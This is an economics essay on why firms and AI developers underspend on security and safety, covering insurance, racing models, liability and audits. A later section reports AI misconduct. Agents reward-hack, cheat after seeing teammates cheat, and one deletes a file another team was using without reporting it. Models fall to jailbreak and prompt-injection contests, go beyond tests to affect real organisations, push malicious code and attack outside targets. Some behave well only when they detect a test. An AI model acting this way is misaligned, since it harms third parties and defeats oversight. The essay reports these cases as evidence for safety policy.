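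Cyber insurance grew from an idea into an industry. In 2005 Rainer Böhme asked the workshop why insurers weren't selling billions of dollars of cover, as optimists had predicted, and had no clear answer. TaoSecurity's *Brief Thoughts on WEIS 2010* (2010), a practitioner's notes, gives a partial explanation. Insurers get good data on a new risk only after years of selling cover for it, and may first charge too much and then too little. They also avoid covering losses that can't be measured quickly, such as those from economic espionage. In 2026 the panel included people from the broker Marsh and the cyber insurer At-Bay, who discussed how they quantify risk.

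The other big change is that researchers measure more. netwars' *The Sutton effect*, a column from the 2026 workshop, describes a paper by Alkarmi, Sarabi and Liu on what breaches cost the public. They studied three large breaches, and in two of them the company's settlement with consumers was less than the lowest estimate of the consumers' costs. The incentive account predicts this gap. But they put the national cost at $7 billion in 2021, or nearly $300 per victim. That is about 0.03% of US GDP, which also gives some support to the tolerance account.

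Moore and two colleagues studied companies' financial statements after attacks instead of their share prices, and found that companies recover less fully than share prices suggest. If so, earlier studies of share prices understated companies' own losses. A third paper found that AI coding tools had so far made little difference to the cybercrime business.

### Influence on governments

The clearest case of influence is a report that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, commissioned in 2007. *Security Economics and The Internal Market*, by Anderson, Böhme and colleagues, made 15 recommendations in 2008, the first of which was a law requiring organisations to announce security breaches. In 2012 Anderson wrote that the European Commission had adopted the idea in its draft data-protection regulation. The regulation has applied since 2018 and requires notification. The report probably helped,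 but most American states already had such laws, and Europe might well have copied them anyway.

The report also recommended standards to make connected equipment secure by default, with vendors liable if they wrongly certified their own products. It advised the EU to reallocate "slices of liability" in response to particular market failures, because one law could not cover all software. The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets standards for connected products, came 16 years later. The EU has not adopted the report's proposed scale of damages for internet providers that are slow to deal with infected machines.

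The ENISA report also recommended that the EU harmonise how banks and customers settle disputes over electronic payments. Britain's refund rule for customers tricked by scammers follows the logic of Anderson's work on cash machines, but this doesn't show that his work influenced the rule. The regulator's work on these scams began with a complaint from the consumer group Which? in 2016.

In a later report for ENISA, Anderson and others studied whether the internet could survive large failures. They worried that one company carried almost a third of the traffic that networks pay others to deliver, but thought it was too early to regulate. Anderson described the report as adopted European policy in *Economics and Security Resource Page*. By 2012, former doctoral students in the field had taken influential jobs in the White House.

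Governments' budgets seem to have changed less. The cybercrime study recommended spending more on catching criminals, but the police got £20 million (3%) of the extra £650 million that Britain allocated to cybersecurity for 2011 to 2015. That budget came before the study, so it shows how far the advice was from ministers' thinking, not that they ignored it.

### Firms still use checklists

The field's best-known formula calculates how much firms should spend on security, but few firms seem to use anything like it. In *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment*, Moore, Dynes and Chang (2015) interviewed 40 executives, mostly heads of security at large organisations. When asked how they set priorities, the executives most often chose industry best practice, followed by frameworks, which are structured lists of risks and controls. Numerical measures such as return on investment came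 fourth, and most executives who chose them ranked them third. One executive refused to tell the board that there was "a 20% chance of a $20 million breach" within five years because he thought the argument wouldn't persuade them. That forecast implies an expected loss of $4 million, so the 37% rule would cap the extra spending at about $1.5 million.

A framework can be little more than a longer checklist. At one firm, the security team often ignored the ten risks that its framework ranked highest and worked on the eleventh, which they thought was the most important. The team then wondered why it was using the framework. Moore and colleagues worried that frameworks might become "the new checkbox", but they also saw a case for imprecision, because the older calculations had required fudged numbers that pleased managers without helping anyone decide. A sensible checklist may well be more useful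 than a formula with guessed inputs, because so little is known about how spending affects breaches.

The interviews also cast some doubt on the used-car analogy. Of the executives, 85% said they had all the information they needed to choose between security products, often from trials and from colleagues at other firms. They may have been wrong, and a household buying antivirus software can't run a trial. IBM, which sponsored the study, found most of the executives, so they may have been better informed than most buyers.

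Studies of American hospitals suggest that checklists have drawbacks. Anderson summarises one by Kwon and Johnson, who found that security measures worked less well when regulation had forced hospitals to adopt them. They suggested that regulators require hospitals to spend a minimum share of the IT budget on security instead of dictating what to buy. Another study found that hospitals with better auditing had better compliance but worse security. However, hospitals that wait for regulation may be more careless to begin with, and those with good audits may simply notice more breaches.

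### Doubts from inside the field

In 2006, Camp pointed out that the field's findings supported opposite conclusions. Share prices fell by more than 2% after an attack became public, which suggested that firms were not worried enough. But waiting for an attack before spending more is reasonable if past attacks are a good guide to future ones, as past floods are to future floods. Camp added that a firm that had never been attacked might only have had "a considerable run of luck". The subject was still open in 2026, when the workshop included a paper on whether attacks lead firms to spend more.

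A paper by Richard Clayton and Ben Collier at the 2024 workshop challenged the usual idea of an incentive. It studied attacks in which criminals send small requests to other people's servers under the victim's address, so that the servers flood the victim with much larger replies. Network operators can stop this, but the work is tedious and mostly protects strangers, and they may lose the fees they earn for carrying the traffic. An early attempt to persuade them had failed, as expected under the usual view of incentives.

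Clayton then began posting a weekly list of the largest attacks in a private chat channel for network engineers, and such attacks fell noticeably, according to net.wars. He and Collier credited senior engineers who had known one another for decades and wanted to keep the internet working. Some criminals may simply have switched to other methods. But if the list caused most of the fall, information and professional pride helped reduce attacks where operators' financial interests had not, and at almost no cost.

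## Why AI developers may spend too little on safety

Frontier AI developers face some of the same incentives as software makers and internet providers. If a criminal uses an AI model to attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss, not the developer that skipped a safety test. A developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't.

Safety research can also help rivals as much as the company that pays for it. A better way to detect when a model is deceiving its users could be worth far more than it costs but, as with fixes for open-source software, might not benefit any one developer enough to justify paying for it. ARI, an American policy group, blames this kind of market failure for slow progress in checking that AI systems are safe. It thinks charities can't provide enough funding and wants the federal government to help pay,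 as it does for medical research.

These arguments give reasons to expect too little spending, but they don't show how large the shortfall is or who causes it. Economists have started to model both.

### One provider and many clients

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers rather than the provider's.

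The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then negotiates a fee with each agency separately. Each agency decides whether to pay for more safety training of its own, and finally the agencies compete for customers. The provider's training helps every agency, while training that an agency pays for helps only that agency but suits its business better.

Accidents cost an agency b/D^β for each unit it sells, where D is the amount of safety data behind its chatbot, b is the cost when D is 1, and β measures how quickly the cost falls as D grows. This has the same form as Gordon and Loeb's first formula for the probability of a breach. The provider's data counts for less than an agency's. In one version, 10,000 of the provider's examples are worth 100 of the agency's own.

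Agencies may spend more than is good for their industry's profits because part of each agency's gain comes from its rivals. Suppose an agency spends $100,000 on training, which saves it $70,000 in accident costs and takes $50,000 of profit from competitors. The agency gains $20,000, but the agencies as a group lose $30,000.

The table applies Tsoy's formulas to agencies with fairly similar services (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and β = 1. It assumes the agencies do at least some of the training themselves.

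| Competing agencies | Safety data compared with the best level for industry profit | Compared with the best level for the industry and its customers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% more | 13% less |
| 5 | 53% more | 3% less |
| 10 | 100% more | 3% more |

The last column includes customers' gains from buying trips but not the harm accidents do to them, so the level that is best for everyone is probably higher.

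The provider, by contrast, may spend too little on safety training. In the main model, its only reward for safety is a higher fee, and it pays for the training before negotiating that fee. Suppose $1 million of training would save ten agencies $150,000 each. If the provider can get half of those savings in fees, the training would bring in only $750,000. The provider therefore doesn't do it, even though the agencies would together have been willing to pay the $1 million.

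As long as the agencies make up the provider's shortfall in training, their chatbots are just as safe, but safety costs more because ten agencies each collect data that the provider could have collected once. If there are enough agencies, though, the provider's training can be so valuable that the agencies do none of their own, and then any shortfall makes the chatbots less safe.

In this model, a minimum safety standard never reduces spending on safety, though a very strict one might drive the provider out of the market or lead the agencies not to use AI. The government might solve the problem of who pays by subsidizing the provider, and it could fund part of the subsidy by taxing the companies involved.

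Tsoy limits the analysis to lower-impact errors that more data gradually reduces, and excludes catastrophes. The main model also has only one provider, whereas frontier developers compete. The analysis therefore applies better to chatbots that give bad advice than to a model that helps a stranger make a weapon, since no client would lose money from the weapon.

### Racing to be first

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competition between firms to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe, or "doom", but slows the firm down.

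They find that splitting the same total resources among more firms makes AGI arrive sooner and makes it more dangerous. A much simpler model than theirs shows why. Suppose a firm's chance of winning is proportional to what it spends on speed, and the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe equals the share of its budget spent on speed. A firm gets the prize only if it wins and no catastrophe follows. With two equal firms, each does best by spending 33% of its budget on speed. With five firms, each does best by spending 44%, and with ten, 47%. Each firm weighs the extra danger against a better chance of winning, and a firm with more rivals can take more of the chance of winning from them.

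If two firms both cut spending on speed to 10%, each would still win half the time, but its chance of getting the prize safely would rise from 33% to 45%. However, either firm could then raise its own chance to 54% by secretly spending 23% on speed.

A smaller promise can also reduce the risk if rivals believe it. If one firm binds itself to spend 28% on speed, the other's best response is to cut its own share to 32%. The risk of catastrophe falls from 33% to 30%, and both firms have a slightly better chance of the prize than before. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that credible commitments to go slower can help everyone, according to an article about their work from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026).

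They also find, more surprisingly, that firms may race even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda's explanation is that a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose winning is worth $100 billion, and whoever wins, there is a 30% chance of a catastrophe that costs every firm $400 billion. The winner then expects to lose $20 billion overall, but a firm that stays out while another wins expects to lose $120 billion.

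| | B races | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A races** | A: −$85 billion; B: −$85 billion | A: −$50 billion; B: −$120 billion |
| **A stays out** | A: −$120 billion; B: −$50 billion | A: $0; B: $0 |

A loses less by racing if B races, but should stay out if B does. The outcome is therefore stable whether both race or neither does, as with the two linked firms deciding whether to buy protection in Kunreuther and Heal's work. With ten firms, one that races regardless is enough to make racing the best choice for the other nine.

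In the full model, this happens once the number of firms passes a critical level. Giving each firm more resources can reduce the risk below that level, because firms spend some of the extra on safety, but increases the risk above it. A limit on computing power could therefore make the race more dangerous in a market with only a few developers.

Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Another option is a public AI project that puts safety first, which could lead private firms to be more cautious too. Bueno de Mesquita adds that companies may sincerely want regulation that binds their rivals, since it would relieve the pressure to cut corners. Agreements among companies might break competition law, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wants the government to clarify when AI companies may work together on safety.

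In 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race to the bottom on safety between AI teams, and found that the danger can rise when teams know more about one another's progress. A team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to take risks that it might not take if it didn't know where it stood.

Researchers have since applied similar reasoning to countries. Investors facing great uncertainty should usually wait, but Tan notes in *The Suicide Region* that the United States and China are speeding up AI development, although both acknowledge the danger of a global catastrophe. Root (2026) finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that shared catastrophic risks could also create conditions for cooperation.

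All these models depend on how much better it is to come first. In the simple model with two firms, neither would gain from speed if both earned the same whoever won. *Against racing to AGI* argues that people who favour racing overestimate its private benefits and underestimate its risks. If so, mistaken beliefs cause some of the racing, and better information might slow it without any change in incentives. The models can't settle this because nobody has measured how much safety a developer gives up when a rival gets closer.

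### Preparing for failures

Most of these models are about preventing accidents. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers neglect what happens when prevention fails. Even very reliable prevention eventually fails. If ten developers each have a 1% chance of a serious failure every year, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one within ten years is 63%.

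In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models, according to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Mengesha finds that these plans commit companies to adding safeguards to a model, or holding it back, when it becomes dangerous enough. They offer much less for a case where, for instance, a model copies itself out of its developer's control but can't improve itself further. The developer, cloud companies and governments might all have to act, and each would learn only then what the others intended to do.

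Preparing for emergencies is a public good, because the firm that keeps a response team on standby pays for it while the benefits go to everyone a failure would have hurt. Companies also have reasons not to say exactly when they would shut down a model. Publishing a threshold leaves them less room to negotiate with regulators and respond to rivals. They also risk embarrassment if they set it badly, because false alarms damage their credibility and missed emergencies let harm build up.

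Uncertainty about where the danger begins makes the problem worse. Mengesha cites experiments in which players could jointly pay to avoid a climate disaster. Cooperation collapsed when the players weren't sure how much warming would trigger the disaster, although they understood what was at stake. AI developers don't know where the dangerous thresholds are either.

Mengesha proposes a public registry of possible emergencies. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. They might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act. A company could still file an impressive plan it couldn't carry out, so regular drills would matter. But even imperfect plans would help with the problem in the table above, where each firm's best choice depends on what it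 expects the others to do.

### How much would be worth spending?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has estimated how much the United States should spend on reducing the risk that AI wipes out humanity. The baseline estimate in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) places no value on future generations.

| Input | Baseline |
|---|---|
| Chance of extinction within ten years if nobody spends anything | 1% |
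| Share of that risk that spending could ever remove | 50% |
| Share of the removable risk that a whole year's GDP would remove | 50% |
| Value of a life | $10 million |

Jones values a life at roughly the figure US agencies use for safety rules. As in the Gordon–Loeb model, spending should continue until the next dollar buys only a dollar of benefit. Jones concludes that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP on AI safety every year for ten years. Across 10 million simulations with other inputs, the average was 8.1%, though the best amount was zero in a third of them. In January 2026 he told Stanford GSB (2026) that the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and the business school put it at 1% of GDP or more, over $310 billion a year.

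The spending percentages in Jones's 2025 paper are too high for its inputs. With GDP per person at about $85,000, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. By Jones's estimate, this spending would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 to someone whose life is valued at $10 million. The paper measures the value of life in years of income but spending as a share of ten years' income, so its formula gives benefits ten times too much weight.

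Correcting this has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. Jones says the best amount to spend at a risk of 0.1% would be zero, so zero is also the corrected answer for his baseline risk of 1%. His 15.8% would be right for a risk of 10%, and his 8.3% for a 0.5% risk would be right for a risk of 5%. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Anyone who expects a risk that high within ten years and accepts his other inputs should still want to spend a great deal. Valuing one future generation as well would justify spending between 2% and 3% of GDP a year even at a risk of 1%.

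The least certain input is how much risk the spending would remove. In Jones's formula, spending the first 1% of a year's GDP removes only 0.7% of the removable risk. This may be too pessimistic, because the first few billion dollars would presumably go to the most promising research.

A break-even calculation avoids guessing how much safety spending would reduce the risk of extinction. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so an extra $1 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 3.4 million. Shareholders in a developer worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, so they would want the same spending to lower the chance by more than 1 in 1,000. This 3,400-fold difference is the strongest reason to expect developers to underspend on preventing catastrophes. It doesn't depend on the error in Jones's formula,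 and it counts only American lives.

According to Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026), researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, used the same approach in 2026 to ask whether a major national investment in trustworthy AI could pay for itself under various assumptions about risks, benefits and costs. Break-even analysis can't show that the spending would work, but it shows what an opponent of it has to believe. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports doing more, even without special concern for the distant future.

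Current spending by developers and governments is harder to estimate. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM is a factor of ten) cites an estimate of just over $100 million worldwide for 2024. That figure is too old to use for 2026, and developers don't generally publish their safety budgets. Even if spending had grown a hundredfold, it would be about $10 billion, or 3% of the $310 billion target that Stanford GSB mentions. But that target rests partly on a faulty calculation, so the ratio is a poor guide to how much more to spend. The break-even figure is a better guide to whether spending another billion dollars is worthwhile.

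### Why developers might spend enough anyway

Developers sell to customers who care whether their products work. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) warns that rushing untrustworthy models to market will "scare away individual and institutional customers". The Federation of American Scientists makes a similar point, citing a poll that found only 32% of Americans trusted AI. Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) argues that even modest advantages in coping with AI accidents could grow into a decisive competitive edge. If so, the firm that moves fastest may not win. Governments are also large customers, and CNAS wants them to use their purchasing to show that they will pay for safe systems.

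Safety work can also make a better product. In one common technique, people rate a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. This reduces toxic replies and makes the model more helpful, which customers will pay for. If a developer spends $50 million on such training and earns $80 million more in sales, it has a financial reason to do the training even if it doesn't care about the effects on strangers.

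These incentives are strongest for failures that customers notice. A bank will pay more for a model that gives its customers fewer wrong answers. It has little reason to pay for one that refuses to help somebody else design a virus, and it couldn't easily check whether the model refuses reliably. Reputation gives developers more reason to prevent frequent small accidents than to prevent a single very large one, since customers can't learn from a disaster that hasn't happened yet.

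Developers do spend something on dangers of this second kind. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Few ordinary customers would have asked for those safeguards. The companies may have feared regulation or public outrage, or their staff may have wanted to prevent the harm, much as network engineers reduced attacks on strangers without being paid to. But adding safeguards just before a release probably cost far less than delaying it would have, so these cases are weak evidence of what a company would do if safety meant losing its lead.

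## Whether unsafe AI comes from weak incentives or unsolved technical problems

More money for AI safety helps only if developers know how to turn it into safer models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes two views of how hard safety is. In the first, it mainly takes competent operations and people who care about it, so a company like Anthropic can probably manage it. In the second, the problems go well beyond that, and the outlook is grim no matter who builds the models.

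Comparing organisations that faced the same technical problem helped show whether weak incentives were causing poor security. Internet providers of similar size differed about a hundredfold in the number of infected machines on their networks, so the worst could probably have done much better. AI developers can be compared in the same way because they use broadly similar methods. If some produce much safer models than others, effort probably matters. If even those that try hardest get poor results, nobody yet knows how to make the models safe.

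### Where developers' results differ

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of AI safety tests. One test measures *reward hacking*, in which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) cheats to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent whose job was to free up space on a shared system. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and reported nothing.

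Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has reward-hacking scores for 20 models. Each score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
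| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The worst model cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best. Google and Anthropic have newer models that cheat much less than their older ones, so a developer can evidently reduce cheating a lot. The scores are imprecise (the plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), but the imprecision is too small to explain a gap between 4% and 50%.

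However, Gray Swan did not measure effort. OpenAI may have spent more on preventing cheating, found a better method, or built a model capable enough to need fewer shortcuts. No developer leads at everything, either. Google's newest models were among the strongest against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Different developers may be working hardest on different failures.

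Customers also notice when an agent fakes its work, so progress on cheating is weak evidence about harms that fall on strangers.

A low score may not carry over to agents that work in teams, either. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. The cheating rate was 94% when the teammate's cheat had succeeded and 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected it.

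### Where effort has not been enough

Gray Swan also runs competitions in which people try to break models' safeguards. In one held in November 2026, attackers succeeded on 0.3% of attempts against the strongest of 24 models and 11.4% against the weakest. If attempts are independent, an attacker needs about six attempts for an even chance of breaking the weakest model and about 230 for the strongest, and 1,000 attempts would give a 95% chance of breaking the strongest. In an earlier contest with more than 272,000 prompt-injection attacks on 13 frontier models, "no model came out clean", according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*.

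Some failures combine carelessness with problems nobody has solved. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI has since stopped leaving internet access on as standard, which was easier to fix than the model's behaviour.

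The model's behaviour is harder to fix. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed this incident and three others on poor operational security and two problems with the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both problems in earlier documents but had not solved them.

Newer Claude models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The models may have been trained better, or they may have realised they were being tested, which Bengio and colleagues say models now do more often. Newer models also don't reliably behave better. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a predecessor of the model with the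 lowest cheating score, attacked outside targets more often than older OpenAI models did.

In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's claim that misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend, posed a low risk of catastrophe (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a reason that will weaken as models improve. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also suspected that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which more effort might well fix.

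Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". It gives four arguments, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of those models. Anthropic rates each argument alone as showing only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". If each argument had a 20% chance of being wrong and they failed independently, all four would be wrong only 0.16% of the time. But if there were a 5% chance that one flaw defeats them all, the chance that all four are wrong would be at least 5%. For example, a model could behave well whenever it detects a test, and Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may detect tests more often than it believes.

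Lindsey (December 2026), of Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also worries that models increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down, which makes problems harder to catch.

Failures that somebody can measure seem easier to fix. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained models to do better on public tests of ten kinds of failure and found a fix for all ten without making the models less capable. Together with Lindsey's statement, this suggests that effort works on known failures, but that nobody knows how to make the improvement carry over to untested situations. This is an inference, since neither source compares known failures with untested situations.

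None of this evidence shows how much additional spending would achieve. Estimating what an extra million dollars buys would require the developers' budgets as well as their Gray Swan scores. Anthropic ran into its difficulties with the time and money it chose to spend while competing with other companies, and it might have got further with ten times as much. A sudden change in incentives would be a better test. If new rules brought the worst models close to the best on tests that developers couldn't see in advance, weak effort would explain most of the gap. If the best models then stopped improving, missing knowledge would be the more likely obstacle to further progress.

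### Liability for a disaster larger than the company

Shareholders can't lose more than their company is worth, so liability only weakly deters a company from risking a catastrophe that would do more damage than that. Lawyers call such a company *judgment-proof*. But Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* emphasizes other reasons for frontier AI developers to take too little care.

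These positions are compatible, because the answer depends on the size of the disaster. The table assumes that a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and that courts make the developer pay all it can.

| Cost of the disaster | Expected loss to everyone | To owners of a $1 trillion developer | To owners of a $5 billion developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
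| $100 billion | $100 million | $100 million | $5 million |
| $20 trillion | $20 billion | $1 billion | $5 million |

Liability could give a very large developer the right incentive to prevent most disasters that could lead to a lawsuit. It works much less well for a start-up, and not at all for human extinction, because no one would be left to bring a claim.

Trout stresses four other problems. Safety research helps rivals, developers race one another, and the founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. An accident at one company would also damage the whole industry's reputation, as the Three Mile Island accident did in nuclear power.

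Liability alone probably does little about these, though this is an inference, not Trout's finding. A founder who puts the annual chance of the table's $100 billion disaster at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 will think it worth spending only $1 million a year to remove the risk, not $100 million. A company that expects to fail if it falls behind has little to lose from a lawsuit several years later.

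### When insurance would make developers safer

An insurer might correct some of these errors, because it would price the risk using its own estimate and not the founder's. But insurance also creates moral hazard, and cyber insurers have a mixed record of overcoming it. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when other pressures to take care are weak and the insurer makes its customers safer by enough to outweigh the moral hazard. The potential is greatest for catastrophes that hurt people who aren't the developer's customers, since the market does least to prevent those.

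The second condition is unlikely to hold by default. Trout proposes requiring the major developers to insure against catastrophes, which ordinary policies usually exclude, but not against routine risks. A single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers, would cover all of these developers. The law would bar a developer from using an insurer it alone owned. Trout also finds that insurance works best alongside rules that make one party pay regardless of fault.

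A single insurer could probably pay for research that no developer would fund alone. Suppose a project costs $50 million and would cut the expected claims against each of five developers by $20 million. No developer would gain by paying for it alone, but an insurer that covers all five would save $100 million in claims. Competing insurers, by contrast, have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers.

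Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and could gain from a mandate, but the company did not fund the research, which the Centre for the Governance of AI helped fund. A more practical worry is that the insurer has no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium, so it would have to rely on inspecting developers, which requires auditors.

### Who hires the auditors

According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The companies will presumably choose and pay the auditors themselves. The same arrangement let security vendors shop around for a lenient laboratory. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the hiring deadline, so the first auditors may start work before the standards exist.

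Factors other than money could also compromise an auditor. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that the non-profit evaluator had no income from AI developers in 2025, but 32% of its revenue was donated from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private ones to developers.

Transluce follows a standard for independent evaluators called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard has large loopholes. For example, AEF-1's check on evaluators' employment misses pending job offers. AEF-1 also can't stop an evaluator from worrying that a harsh report will cost it access to the next model. This problem would remain even if governments paid every evaluator, because the developer would still control access.

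Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review, yet it redacted nothing, and METR published its criticisms. This is some evidence against the idea that evaluators who depend on access never publish bad news. But if a developer had vetoed a review, or an evaluator had softened one in advance, the public might not know.

The October review relied entirely on Anthropic's own report. METR had much more access in November, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions. It agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought the models might already have crossed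 the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Readers can't check that judgment against the redacted evidence. Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluators will produce meaningful oversight.

The security evidence suggests that a government or an insurer should pick the auditor, charge the developer for the audit, and have a legal right to the unredacted findings. AISI, a government body, already comes close because it tests models before release and publishes unflattering results. An insurer would have a stronger motive than a government to choose a strict auditor, because it would pay for losses from problems a lenient one missed.

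### Cloud providers and approval prompts

Banks were the best place to stop spammers, because spammers struggled to replace them. Cloud companies might play that role for AI, though this is only an argument by analogy. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialised chips, and a developer that lost its supplier could not easily find another.

The analogy has limits. Google and Meta run their models in their own data centres, so no outside provider can cut them off. Some cloud companies compete with the developers they host and could profit from shutting one down. People can also run smaller downloadable models on their own machines. The four models with downloadable weights in Gray Swan's cheating test cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, far more often than the leaders. Cloud providers would probably be more useful for stopping a known emergency, such as a model copying itself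 to rented machines, than for policing how carefully developers train their models.

Many AI agents ask the user to approve risky actions. This leaves prevention to users, as certificate warnings did, and users will probably respond the same way. Suppose each request takes five seconds to read and one in 10,000 is harmful. Users then spend about 14 hours reading requests for every harmful one, and that time is worth about $200 at the hourly rate Herley used. If habit makes them miss four out of five harmful requests, each one they stop costs about $1,000 of their time.

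Prompts can still be worthwhile for rare, irreversible actions such as large payments. But they would have done little for the team whose file the agent deleted, because the person approving the deletion might not have known who was using the file. The owner of the shared system could have made a single change that blocked everyone from deleting files in use.

### What this means for alignment researchers

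If developers adopt safety methods for the same reasons that firms adopt security tools, a method's cost may matter more than how much harm it prevents, though this too is inference. Suppose a way of monitoring models would prevent $200 million of harm a year, of which the developer would bear $20 million. If it costs $50 million a year to run, the developer won't use it. The developer would use it if the running cost fell to $15 million, but not if it prevented twice as much harm, because that would save the developer only $40 million.

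Researchers can also consider who benefits from a safety method. Google's switch to Rust saved its programmers time as well as preventing flaws, and a method that finds hidden misalignment will spread faster if it also helps engineers work out why a model fails at ordinary tasks. When a method benefits only people outside the company, making it cheaper may not be enough, and researchers would then have to convince regulators, insurers and auditors, who can more easily require a method that already works on a large model than one that exists only in a paper.

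Some research could make audits work better. Lindsey's team is developing ways to monitor a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. Outside auditors can use such methods only if the developer lets them see inside the model, and Anthropic's redactions show that a developer can be reluctant to let anyone publish what they find there. Anthropic's stated reason for those redactions would no longer apply if an auditor could confirm a safety result without learning how the developer built the model.
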